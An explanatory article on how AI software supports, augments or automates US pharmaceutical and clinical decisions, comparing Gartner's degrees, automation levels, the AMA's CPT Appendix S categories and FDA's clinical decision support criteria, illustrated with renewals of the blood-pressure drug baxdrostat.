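# Decision support, augmentation and automation: how far AI influences pharmaceutical and clinical decisions

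## Decisions about medicines and the people who answer for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in many of the decisions that bring a medicine from a factory to a patient. The software may supply a fact or a prediction and let a person decide, recommend what to do, or make the decision and carry it out. People such as quality inspectors, drug safety staff, marketers, doctors, pharmacists and insurers used to make these decisions without AI, and the law holds most of them, or their employers, responsible for the result.

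This section uses one drug to show the main decisions. In May 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, approved baxdrostat, a blood-pressure tablet that AstraZeneca sells as Baxfendy. It blocks the body's production of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2026), it is the first drug of its class and is for adults whose blood pressure stays too high on other medicines. In the main trial, patients who added 1 mg or 2 mg a day to their existing drugs had lower systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) after 12 weeks than patients who added a placebo. The rules described below are American.

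### The labelling, and use outside it

When FDA approves a drug, it also approves the labelling, which lists the drug's approved uses, doses and risks for clinicians. AstraZeneca's *BAXFENDY (baxdrostat) tablets, for oral use* (2026) covers adults whose blood pressure other drugs have not controlled, and only in combination with other blood-pressure drugs. The usual dose is 2 mg once a day, or 1 mg for patients at raised risk of high potassium or low sodium in the blood. In 12-week trials, 10.2% of patients on 2 mg had high potassium as a side effect, compared with 6.6% on 1 mg and 2.5% on placebo. Too much potassium can upset the heart's rhythm, and AstraZeneca instructs clinicians to test patients' blood before treatment and periodically during it.

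Any use outside the labelling is "off-label". FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives the examples of a different disease, a different form of the drug and a different dose. Prescribing Baxfendy as a patient's only blood-pressure drug would be off-label, and so would prescribing 4 mg a day. A doctor may generally do either if the doctor judges it medically appropriate for the patient. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that this is because FDA regulates the drug and has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. The Service estimates that off-label prescribing makes up more than half of drug use in cancer care.

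So the labelling binds the doctor much less tightly than it binds the company, which has to keep its advertising in line with it.

### What the company decides

A batch of tablets cannot leave the factory until the company's quality control unit releases it. The rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit the authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished product. eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution* requires laboratory tests to confirm that the batch meets its specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. eCFR's *Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve the production records before release. If the yield is unexpectedly high or low and nobody can explain it, the company must investigate, and must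 include any other batches that the same fault may have affected. A mix-up between Baxfendy's pink 1 mg tablets and yellow 2 mg tablets, for example, could double the dose for patients who need the lower one.

Once the drug is on sale, the company receives reports of harm from doctors, patients, journals and its own studies. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to review all of them promptly, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was the cause. A complaint that the drug didn't work also counts. Someone in the company's safety department must then decide whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and a birth defect are serious by definition, and other events can be serious based on "appropriate medical judgment". An event is unexpected if it is missing from the current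 labelling. If a case is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to FDA within 15 calendar days. Most of the rest go into a periodic report, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

Suppose a patient taking Baxfendy is hospitalised with high potassium. The case is serious, but the labelling lists high potassium, so it seems to belong in the quarterly report. If the patient's heart stopped, the decision is harder, because an event also counts as unexpected when it is more severe or more specific than the one in the labelling. (The regulation's example is death of liver tissue when the labelling lists only raised liver enzymes.) If the company classifies the event as unexpected, FDA learns of the case within 15 days; otherwise, it may take up to four months. The company is responsible for classifying the event correctly, and FDA can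 withdraw its approval of a drug whose maker fails to keep the required records and make the reports.

By contrast, the regulator checks advertisements after they appear. According to FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads*, an advertisement that makes claims for a drug must include at least one approved use and the most significant risks, and must present benefits and risks in balance. Lowering blood pressure reduces strokes and heart attacks, but AstraZeneca states in Baxfendy's labelling that no controlled trial has shown that the drug itself does so. An advertisement that said the tablet prevents strokes would probably overstate the evidence.

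FDA does not normally review drug advertisements before the public sees them. It has told consumers that, except in unusual instances, it cannot require companies to submit advertisements for approval before using them. Companies submit them on a standard form when they first run, according to the law-firm guide Mondaq's *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2022*. Prior approval is therefore normally left to the company's own reviewers, typically from its legal, medical and regulatory departments, who check each advertisement and sign it off.

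FDA now responds to their mistakes more quickly than it used to. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, counts about 65 letters that FDA sent to drug makers on one day in September 2025, and 16 more by mid-February 2026, some of them about material for clinicians. AstraZeneca received one over another product. *FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (Pape, 2026) reports that FDA objected to a commercial featuring teenagers because it implied that patients aged 2 to 17 could give themselves the product, which its label did not support.

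Sales representatives take the same claims to doctors in person. Rules govern what they may claim, as well as gifts and payments. The company's sales managers decide which doctors they visit. This is a commercial decision that drug law barely restricts and no regulator approves, though privacy law may limit the data managers use to make it. The decision still matters indirectly to patients, because companies pay for these visits to change what doctors prescribe.

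### What clinicians and insurers decide

A doctor or another licensed prescriber decides whether a particular patient should take Baxfendy. State licensing law determines who may prescribe, and malpractice law exposes prescribers to liability if their care falls below the professional standard, but neither determines whether that patient should take the drug.

The next decision is the dose. On paper it is a choice between two tablets, and AstraZeneca gives examples of patients at raised risk of high potassium: people aged 65 and over, people with diabetes or chronic kidney disease, and people on other drugs that raise potassium. Much of the rest is left open. Clinicians should test the blood "periodically", with no stated interval, and more often in patients at raised risk. If potassium rises too high, they should treat it and *consider* interrupting or stopping the drug. They are told to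 stop it permanently only if clinically significant high potassium recurs, and someone still has to decide what is clinically significant.

Whoever renews a prescription is deciding that the patient still needs the drug and that their potassium level is still safe, even though renewal looks simple. This is usually the prescriber, but sometimes a pharmacist or nurse where state law and local arrangements allow it. Checking the potassium level requires a reasonably recent blood test, and someone who signs the renewal without looking for one is still making both decisions.

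An insurer, or a pharmacy benefit manager (a firm that runs drug coverage for insurers), decides whether to pay for a drug, within the terms of the insurance contract and under insurance law. It may require advance approval of the prescription, for instance based on evidence that the patient has already tried cheaper drugs. Refusing to pay does not forbid the drug, but it has much the same effect for a patient who cannot afford it.

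### How AI enters a decision

Several kinds of software can take part in these decisions. A *predictive model* uses data on many past cases to compute a number for a new one, such as the chance that this patient's potassium will pass a given threshold on 2 mg. A *large language model* is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce likely continuations of the text a user gives it. This lets it summarise a medical record, answer a question or draft a letter, but it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. An *AI agent*, in current usage, is usually a language model that can use other software to search records, fill in forms and send orders. It works through a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

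Some of this software is legally a *medical device*. US law defines a device largely by its purpose. Broadly, it is a product that the maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly by chemical action in the body. A program that calculates insulin doses can meet this definition, as can an insulin pump, and FDA may then require evidence about the program before it goes on sale. A program that plans sales visits does not meet the definition, while programs that advise doctors may or may not, depending on fairly complicated legal tests.

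Researchers who study automation often split a decision into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice. AI can enter at any of them. For the dose of Baxfendy, it might look like this:

- **Gathering:** a language model goes through the patient's record and pulls out the latest potassium result, the kidney function and the list of current medicines.
- **Analysing:** a predictive model estimates the patient's risk of high potassium at each dose.
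- **Choosing:** a program proposes 1 mg, with an early repeat blood test.
- **Acting:** an agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy and books the test.

The same split applies to the company's decisions. For a report of harm, software could extract the facts from a doctor's email, compare the event with the labelling, select the 15-day route and submit the form. The split also applies to the regulator's work. Pape notes that FDA has announced new AI tools that will help it find advertisements that break the rules. FDA would then be using AI to gather and analyse information when deciding whether to send a company a letter.

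AI seems to matter even before the third step, and a doctor who picks the dose personally may not be in control of it. If the summary of the record leaves out the patient's diabetes, the doctor may choose 2 mg in good faith and never learn that there was a reason to choose otherwise. Although the doctor made the choice, the omission two steps earlier would have largely determined it.

At the choosing step, the software gives a *recommendation*, which is either one action for a person to take or a ranking of several. "Prescribe 1 mg" is a recommendation, whereas "This patient has a 15% risk of high potassium" (an invented figure) is information. An *override* occurs when a person rejects what the software suggested or reverses what it did. A doctor can override the software when it is right as easily as when it is wrong, so the number of overrides does not by itself measure good judgment.

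*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and it takes two forms. A person may follow a wrong suggestion, as when a program proposes 2 mg for a 70-year-old with diabetes and the doctor approves it. Or a person may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a patient has started another drug that raises potassium, no warning appears, and the doctor does not check. The second form is harder to spot afterwards because the record contains no wrong suggestion.

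### The person who signs

Nearly all the rules above predate this software, and they assume that somebody in the responsible role is doing the thinking. A case from April 2026 shows what can happen when nobody is. FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small manufacturer. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the company had relied on AI to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate oversight by its quality staff. Purolea had also never validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably yields what it should. Staff told the inspectors that the AI agent had never identified that requirement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. This is the second form of automation bias, on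 the scale of a whole company. FDA did not accept the explanation, and Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

In the letter, FDA went further than the case required and wrote that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This establishes who signs the document, but not how much that person must check before signing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) discusses this question. One possible standard would reduce the amount of review as the tool proves more reliable. Unless FDA clearly accepts this approach, quality staff who may be held accountable for a violation have strong reason to keep checking everything, which would use up much of the time AI was supposed to save.

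A quality manager who signs off a hundred AI-drafted documents in an afternoon is unlikely to have made a decision about each one. The same concern applies to a doctor working through a queue of proposed prescription renewals, or a safety assessor reviewing cases that software has already sorted. When AI shapes these decisions, it is unclear whether the person named as responsible still makes them.

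## Support, augmentation and automation defined

A doctor who signs a renewal may have worked out the answer from a blood test, agreed with a program's proposal, or not stopped something the program was about to do. The record can look much the same in each case. Business consulting, engineering research and medical billing have terms for telling these cases apart, but they use the same words with different meanings.

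### Gartner's three degrees

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published definitions of decision support, augmentation and automation in 2021. Starita (2021), in *Would You Let Artificial Intelligence Make Your Pay Decisions?*, wrote them for managers who decide what to pay their staff, but they apply to most decisions. She calls the three "degrees":

- *Decision support:* employees make the decision, with help from descriptive, diagnostic or predictive analytics.
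- *Decision augmentation:* the system uses predictive or prescriptive analytics to recommend a decision, or several alternatives, to a person.
- *Decision automation:* the system uses predictive or prescriptive analytics and makes the decision itself.

Descriptive analytics reports what has happened, such as a patient's potassium results over the past year. Diagnostic analytics looks for the reason, which might be a new drug the patient started in March. Predictive analytics estimates what will happen, and prescriptive analytics works out what to do about it.

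According to Starita, the three degrees differ in the analytics they use and in who or what makes the decision. Predictive models appear in all three definitions, so knowing that a hospital has one doesn't tell you which degree it is using. Knowing who makes the decision identifies only automation, because a person decides under both support and augmentation. Those two differ in whether the software makes a recommendation.

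For decisions about medicines, it seems simpler to leave out the analytics and define each degree by what a person still has to do. In decision support, AI supplies information or predictions, and a person decides what to do. In decision augmentation, AI recommends one or more actions, and a person accepts, changes or rejects them. In decision automation, AI makes a decision that takes effect unless a person steps in.

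Starita's definitions leave open how to classify software that makes a decision a person can still veto. The words "unless a person steps in" make this automation, because the software's choice goes ahead if nobody acts.

Starita says that automation offers speed, scale and consistency, and that decision support leaves room for expertise, common sense and even gut feeling. Her rule for choosing among support, augmentation and automation is based on urgency and complexity.

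### Ten levels and four steps

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers decades earlier. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. How much an operator should hand over to the computer was a practical question for them, and they proposed a scale of ten levels. Its best-known wording comes from a later paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In paraphrase:

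1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
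9. It acts, and tells the person only if the computer decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 3 to 5 correspond roughly to augmentation. Levels 6 to 10 are all automation and differ mostly in what the person is told afterwards. That difference matters for prescriptions, since a doctor who never learns that software has renewed one cannot reverse the renewal.

Decision support is harder to place. Taylor, in *Some Thoughts on the Levels of Automation of a Decision*, pointed out that the list has no level between no help and a full set of options. It therefore leaves out systems that present the information a person needs without attempting the decision, although such systems are very common. He also objected that permission and vetoes appear on the list only after the computer has narrowed the options to one. He had come across systems that show several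 options, mark one as preferred, and act on it unless the user stops them. Others act on the preferred option at once and let the user switch to another for a limited time.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already partly answered the complaint about information. They rated automation separately for four steps: gathering, analysing, choosing and acting. The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting. For gathering, software with a low rating might highlight part of a record and leave the rest in view, while software with a high rating might show the person only the parts it has selected.

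On this approach, a system has a profile of four ratings. In the case of the doctor who picked 2 mg of Baxfendy because a summary left out the patient's diabetes, the software offered no help with the choice, so it rates at the bottom of the scale for choosing and acting. Calling the whole arrangement "decision support" is correct but rather misleading, because the software rates near the top for gathering information, which is where the mistake happened.

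The single scale is still more popular, perhaps because one number is easier to remember than four. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Like the ten levels, the three degrees mostly describe choosing and acting, so anyone who uses them should also ask how much the software did before the choice.

### In the loop and on the loop

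The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a cycle of observing a situation, deciding, acting and observing the result. In engineering, a human "in the loop" usually means that the cycle cannot continue until a person does something. A human "on the loop" watches a cycle that runs by itself and can interrupt it. For example, a doctor who must approve each prescription renewal is in the loop, while a doctor who can stop renewals before they go out is on the loop.

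Vendors apply the "loop" phrases to support, augmentation and automation differently. *What is Decision Intelligence?*, a guide from the decision-software vendor Aera Technology, equates decision support with a human in the loop, augmentation with a human *on* the loop, and automation with a human out of the loop. But in its description of augmentation, a person "makes the final call to execute, change or reject the decision", which most engineers would call being in the loop. *Augmented Intelligence vs Autonomous AI*, a guide from the vendor Moveo, uses "human in the loop" for the same arrangement, in which AI makes a recommendation and a person keeps authority over the final decision.

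Aera's usage has a precedent at Gartner. In *Increase Human and Machine Intelligence Through Reciprocal Augmentation*, Tohamy (2021) wrote that people on the loop rely heavily on analytics but remain the main decision makers. The people she called "out of the loop" still supervise the system and sometimes intervene, so an engineer would probably describe them as on the loop.

Suppose a clinic buys prescription renewal software sold as having a "human on the loop", and the doctor responsible for it is off sick for a day. Under Aera's definition of the term, no renewals would go out that day, but under the definition engineers usually use, all of them would. A buyer would learn more by asking what happens when nobody responds than by relying on the term.

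### The billing classification

Doctors and hospitals in the United States use codes to tell insurers what they did for a patient. The main set is Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Appendix S of CPT sorts medical services that use AI into three categories: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Companies and medical societies consult the appendix when they apply for a new code, and the category can appear in the code's official description. For example, one code listed by AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, covers an assessment of cardiac risk from "augmentative software analysis" of the fat around blood vessels.

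The classification is fairly new and its use is growing. When the AMA's editorial panel first saw it in 2021, CPT had one code for an AI service. The panel has since accepted 43, for code years 2021 through 2028, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026 the panel approved a revision. *Run, Don’t Walk* (2026), a post on the consultant's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls it the 2027 version.

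AMA's *CPT Appendix S* contains the current tests. The AMA classifies software by its output and by that output's role in a patient's care, and deliberately leaves "AI" undefined. A short formula and a large neural network should therefore fall into the same category if they produce the same score for the same purpose. The tests rely heavily on the term *derived parameter*, which means a number or category that the software has worked out, such as an index, score or classification.

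- *Assistive:* the software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter or drawing a conclusion. A clinician must interpret the data and write the report.
- *Augmentative:* the software derives a parameter that is different in kind from the data that went in. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The software does not interpret the result or draw a conclusion from it.
- *Autonomous:* the software derives parameters and interprets them without a clinician taking part at the time. Its output establishes a definitive diagnosis, recommends a specific action, or goes on to start one.

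The AMA divides the autonomous category into numbered levels:

- *Level I:* the software makes a recommendation, and a clinician has to use judgment to implement or reject it.
- *Level II:* the software is about to act on its recommendation, and a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for instance after an alert.
- *Level III:* the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician intervenes. Clinicians oversee its performance, typically over many actions, to see whether it is meeting the medical goals.

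An augmentative output also needs supporting evidence. If clinicians already use an equivalent measure, the applicant should show that the software's output matches it. If the output is new, the applicant should show that it affects how clinicians manage patients.

In this scheme, "autonomous" describes how the software reaches its conclusion, and the level describes what happens next. The AMA explains in its definitions that "automatically" refers only to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. Level I software therefore counts as autonomous even though it only produces a recommendation and does nothing to the patient. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that wrote the original classification, told the AMA that autonomous devices would still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician". That describes Level I well but fits Level III less well, because there the doctor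 may judge the software's record over many patients without having considered the patient whose treatment it has just changed.

The 2025 edition, published as AMA's *Appendix S*, based the classification on the work that "the machine" performed. Assistive machines detected data, augmentative ones analysed or quantified it, and autonomous ones interpreted it. Almost any software analyses data in some sense, and the AMA reports that applicants and reviewers wanted a clearer boundary, particularly between assistive and augmentative. The panel therefore based the revised classification on the output instead. It also dropped the rule that a clinician must interpret and report every augmentative result. The clinician's work may now be part of an ordinary consultation, in which the score is one of several facts considered.

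Some of the boundaries are still unclear. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) consists mainly of two critiques of the revision, one by ChatGPT and one by Claude. It is therefore a poor authority on how the AMA's panel will behave, but readers can check its objections against the AMA's text, and a couple of them are valid.

The AMA says that assistive outputs may include the words "risk for", but it also lists risk scores as augmentative outputs. In the 2025 edition, its example of an assistive service was an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). A probability calculated from a raw recording looks very much like a derived parameter, so it is unclear why this assessment is assistive when the risk assessment based on fat around blood vessels is augmentative.

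The other concerns software that acts without deriving anything. An insulin pump, for example, might stop delivery whenever a glucose reading falls below a fixed number. Its output looks assistive because it works from a raw reading, but its behaviour puts it at Level III. The AMA might reply that "too low" is a derived category. The pump is easier to classify under the three degrees, where it counts as automation because it decides and acts, however simple the rule.

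### The same words in different places

The table applies each vocabulary to the same software. The AMA's categories and the ten levels do not match Gartner's degrees exactly, so the rows show the most natural reading of each definition. The last column covers only choosing and acting.

| What the software does | Gartner's degree, from Starita | Appendix S category, from the AMA | Position of the person, from Aera Technology | Ten-level scale |
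|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the latest potassium result | Support | Assistive | In the loop | 1 |
| Gives a risk score without a conclusion | Support | Augmentative | In the loop | 1 |
| Recommends an action that a doctor must accept or reject | Augmentation | Autonomous, Level I | On the loop | 4 or 5 |
| Announces an action and takes it unless a doctor objects | Automation | Autonomous, Level II | Out of the loop | 6 |
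| Acts, while a doctor oversees the results | Automation | Autonomous, Level III | Out of the loop | 7 or higher |

"Augmentative" and "augmentation" never appear in the same row. When a company calls its product augmentative in the AMA's sense, the product provides a number, but a hospital manager who has read Gartner may expect a recommendation. The word "autonomous" could cause a worse misunderstanding. A patient who hears that an autonomous program handled her prescription might reasonably assume that no doctor looked at it, but under Level I a doctor had to approve it.

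### One renewal request

Take a 68-year-old patient with diabetes who has been on 1 mg of Baxfendy for a year and asks for more. Her last potassium test was five months ago and the result was normal. Three weeks ago a different doctor put her on another drug that raises potassium. (The patient and all the figures are invented.)

Without AI, her doctor opens the record, finds the test, notices the new drug and decides that five months is too long. The doctor orders a blood test and renews the tablets for 30 days, so that the patient does not run out in the meantime.

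*Assistive* software, a form of decision support, shows the doctor the latest potassium result, its date and the current medicines when the doctor opens the request. This saves a few minutes of searching, but the doctor still has to recognise why the new drug matters. The main danger is that the list of medicines may be out of date.

*Augmentative* software adds a score, such as an 18% chance that the patient's potassium will be too high within three months. This is still decision support, because the doctor decides whether that risk is high enough to act on, and whether to order a blood test, renew the prescription for a shorter period or change the drug.

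*Autonomous Level I* is decision augmentation, despite its name. The screen reads "Renew for 30 days and test potassium this week." The doctor can accept that, shorten the renewal to 14 days, or reject it and phone the patient. The pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor responds.

At *autonomous Level II*, the doctor receives a message at two o'clock saying that at three the software will send the 30-day renewal and book the blood test unless the doctor presses a button to stop it. The doctor is seeing patients until five and doesn't read the message, so the renewal goes out. This is decision automation, and it would still be decision automation if the doctor had read the message and agreed with it.

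*Autonomous Level III* is also decision automation. The software sends the renewal, books the test and uses the result to decide on the next renewal. Once a month the doctor reviews how these patients are doing, including how many developed high potassium and how many have their blood pressure under control.

The proposed treatment and the medical reasoning behind it are the same at all three autonomous levels, but the levels differ in when a person checks the decision. At Level I, a person checks each decision before it takes effect (*prior review*). Level II gives the doctor a chance to do this but does not ensure that it happens. At Level III, a person checks some or all of the decisions afterwards (*retrospective review*).

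A real service would probably mix the degrees. It might renew straightforward requests by itself (a pilot in Utah has tested automated renewals) and pass the rest to a doctor, which is called *escalation*. The renewals would be automation, while the escalated requests may involve support or augmentation, depending on whether the service sends a recommendation with the case. Sorting the requests is also an important automated decision, because if the software had missed the new drug, it might have treated this patient's request as straightforward, and no doctor would have seen it.

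### Hard cases

In most cases, software is support if its output does not specify what to do. If the output does, the software is automation when its choice would take effect even if nobody responded, and augmentation otherwise. Some common designs are harder to classify this way.

Suppose the software lists "renew for 30 days with a blood test", "renew for a year" and "stop the drug", in that order. If it puts the options it rates highest first, the list is a recommendation and the software is augmenting the decision. An alphabetical list of everything a doctor could do is closer to support, provided it is complete, because leaving an option out also steers the doctor, and less visibly than ranking it last.

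The same software can influence different decisions to different degrees, so it helps to name the decision before the degree of influence. For example, a list of 60 patients ranked by risk shows a doctor which renewal request to open first, but not what to do with it. The list is support for the renewal decision, but a recommendation for how the doctor spends the morning.

A renewal form opens with "12 months" already ticked, and the doctor signs it. This is augmentation, because nothing would have happened without the signature. But the doctor needs several clicks and a reason to disagree, compared with one click to agree.

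A case is harder to classify if the doctor must sign a form to close the visit and the form includes a pre-ticked potassium test, which goes ahead unless the doctor notices the tick and removes it. This is still augmentation by the definitions, because a clinician signs the order before it takes effect. But it only just qualifies, because it works like a veto from the doctor's point of view.

**A single option.** Software that shows only "renew for 30 days" is at level 4 of the ten-level scale. It is augmentation as long as the doctor is free to do something else. Showing one option influences the doctor more than putting the same option at the top of a list, because the doctor has to think of the alternatives unaided, but both are augmentation.

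The classification does change if the software blocks the alternatives. For example, a system might refuse to send any renewal for a patient who hasn't had a potassium test in the past six months. The refusal takes effect by itself, so it is automated, even if the doctor can override it by typing a reason. People seem to notice automation more readily when software does something than when it prevents something, but blocking a renewal can also harm a patient who runs out of tablets.

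**An action that proceeds unless someone stops it within an hour** is automation, at level 6 of the older scale. Its level in the AMA's classification depends on whether an hour is a "reasonable opportunity" to stop it, and the AMA gives no minimum time. One of the critiques in Discoveries in Health Policy considers a 30-second alert and concludes that nobody could say whether it belongs at Level II or Level III. The same problem applies, less severely, to an hour, which may be plenty at noon, when someone is watching the inbox, but useless at three in the morning. If people have no real chance to stop the action, the system is in practice at Level III, possibly without the monitoring that Level III requires.

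If the default is reversed, so that a recommended renewal lapses after an hour without a response, the system is augmenting the decision because its recommendation has not taken effect. This can still be unsafe, because the patient has no tablets even though nobody decided that she should stop taking them.

Taylor's case of reversing an action afterwards is also automation. The software sends the prescription, and the doctor can cancel it for the next few hours. How much this protects the patient depends on how easily the action can be reversed. The doctor can easily cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, but can't undo a dose she has already taken.

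### On paper and in use

All these classifications depend on the system's design. The *degree on paper* is what the design, instructions and contract provide for. The *degree in use* is how much of the decision the software determines in routine use, which can be higher or lower.

One critique in Discoveries in Health Policy raises the question of what should happen when a physician must sign every report but almost never changes the recommendation. Formally, this is augmentation, or Level I in the AMA's terms. Suppose a doctor approves 200 proposed prescription renewals in 50 minutes, or 15 seconds each. That is enough time to read a name and a dose, but probably not to open the record and look for a recent blood test. For most of those patients, the software made the decision and the doctor provided the required signature.

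A low rate of overrides does not prove this by itself. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful doctor will also accept nearly everything, but should reject the one wrong proposal. A clinic could check whether its doctors do so by adding a few proposals it knows to be wrong, in a test that cannot reach real patients, and counting how many they catch. It could also hide the recommendation for a sample of requests and see whether the doctors reach the same answer. The software's logs might show whether anyone opened the potassium result before approving. Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI suggestions give some reason to expect poor results.

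The degree in use can also rise without any change to the software. For example, a company sells a risk score, which is decision support. A clinic then adopts a rule that any patient scoring above 20% must stop the drug until a doctor has seen them, and a nurse applies it. The score now works as a recommendation, or as something stronger if the nurse has no discretion. If the clinic programs its records system to apply the rule, the result is automation, even though the maker designed the product to inform people and may never learn of the new use. Under the AMA's classification, the software would presumably still be augmentative because its output has not changed.

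Movement in the other direction is also fairly common. Staff who don't trust an automated system may check each of its decisions before letting it through, so a system meant to automate decisions only augments them in practice. Quality staff who recheck everything their AI tool produces do much the same. A doctor who closes every AI suggestion unread is practising without AI, even if the clinic has paid for it.

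Outsiders mostly see the degree of AI influence described on paper. The AMA's panel classifies a service based on an application, and a hospital buys software based on a description. Finding out the degree in actual use requires logs, timings and some willingness to test colleagues. That degree may differ between two doctors who use the same screen, or for one doctor between a quiet afternoon and a Monday morning with 200 requests waiting.

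## When clinical software recommends and when it directs

US law also classifies clinical software by its documented design, particularly what its maker intends it to do. If a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device, a company can sell it without seeking FDA's permission. Whether the program counts as a device depends largely on whether the clinician can judge its advice.

### The four criteria

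In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One of them is *clinical decision support software*, which informs or advises clinicians. The name is broader than "decision support" as defined above, because it also covers software that recommends an action. To escape the definition, a software function must meet all four of these criteria, given here in paraphrase:

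1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health care professional, or provide recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
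4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

FDA has issued guidance on how it interprets these criteria, but the guidance does not bind companies or FDA itself. It published a final version in September 2022 and a revised one on 6 January 2026. On 29 January, it replaced the revision with a corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which removed two leftover references to time-critical decisions. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but FDA mentions AI in it only in passing, as one method a developer might describe.

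The first two criteria concern the data that the software uses. A potassium result in a patient's record is medical information, so software can use it and stay exempt. Software that calculates the potassium level from the chemical reaction in the laboratory's instrument is a device, because it analyses a signal. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because those readings form a pattern, whereas a single glucose result is medical information. FDA also expects the information to have an accepted relevance to the patient's care, based on sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

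### Why a specific answer fails the third criterion

FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that informs or influences a clinician's decision, but not software intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. It puts software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" in the latter group. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but a single treatment does not. This presumably holds even for wording as mild as "consider amoxicillin", since that is still a specific output.

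FDA gave its reasons more fully in its 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed under the title *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). FDA thought that people are more likely to accept an answer without weighing other information when they see only one than when they see a list, so it treated a single answer as a substitute for judgment. It also counted treatment plans for specific patients and risk scores as specific outputs.

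This line differs from the one between support and augmentation. Under the 2022 guidance, a ranked list of treatments, which is augmentation, could go unregulated, but a risk score, which is only support, could not.

In 2026 FDA kept its reading of the criterion and added an exception. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, FDA intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*: the software is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. FDA's examples include a treatment plan for cognitive impairment and a score for the risk of heart trouble, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

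The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why FDA did not simply read the criterion more broadly. They note that the result for developers is the same for now, but that FDA can withdraw its discretion whenever it sees a need. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the law firm Covington, adds in discussing investment that such a policy may not outlast the administration that adopted it.

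Some summaries miss the distinction. The law firm Cooley, for example, writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that software with a single recommendation can count as "non-device". But in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of FDA's March town hall for industry, FDA staff said that such software fails the third criterion for non-device status and that FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements for it.

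FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". When someone asked at the town hall about software that gives a single risk score, FDA's Aneesh Deoras replied that the exception applies where providing a single score is clinically appropriate. The developer is therefore left to decide, at least at first, whether a single score meets that condition.

### Time to review, and something to review

The fourth criterion requires that the clinician can review the basis for the advice. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails it because, in FDA's view, the clinician is unlikely to have time to do so. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

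FDA has not set a number of hours within which a decision counts as urgent. A program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is too urgent to be exempt from regulation as a device, but Deoras said that this is not true of every program concerned with harm in that period. Neither use in intensive care nor producing an alert determines whether software is exempt. Two of FDA's examples involve digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Software can flag low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin and remain exempt, provided the doctor can review the basis for the warning. Software that assesses whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning, and indicates the antidote for those at high risk, is a device because it gives a specific answer to an urgent question.

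Other cases are less obvious. FDA treats a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, but does not specify how far ahead the program predicts. A developer whose software predicts admissions over the next three months would have to guess whether FDA considers it time-critical.

If there is time, the clinician also needs something to review. FDA recommends that the developer provide:

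- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
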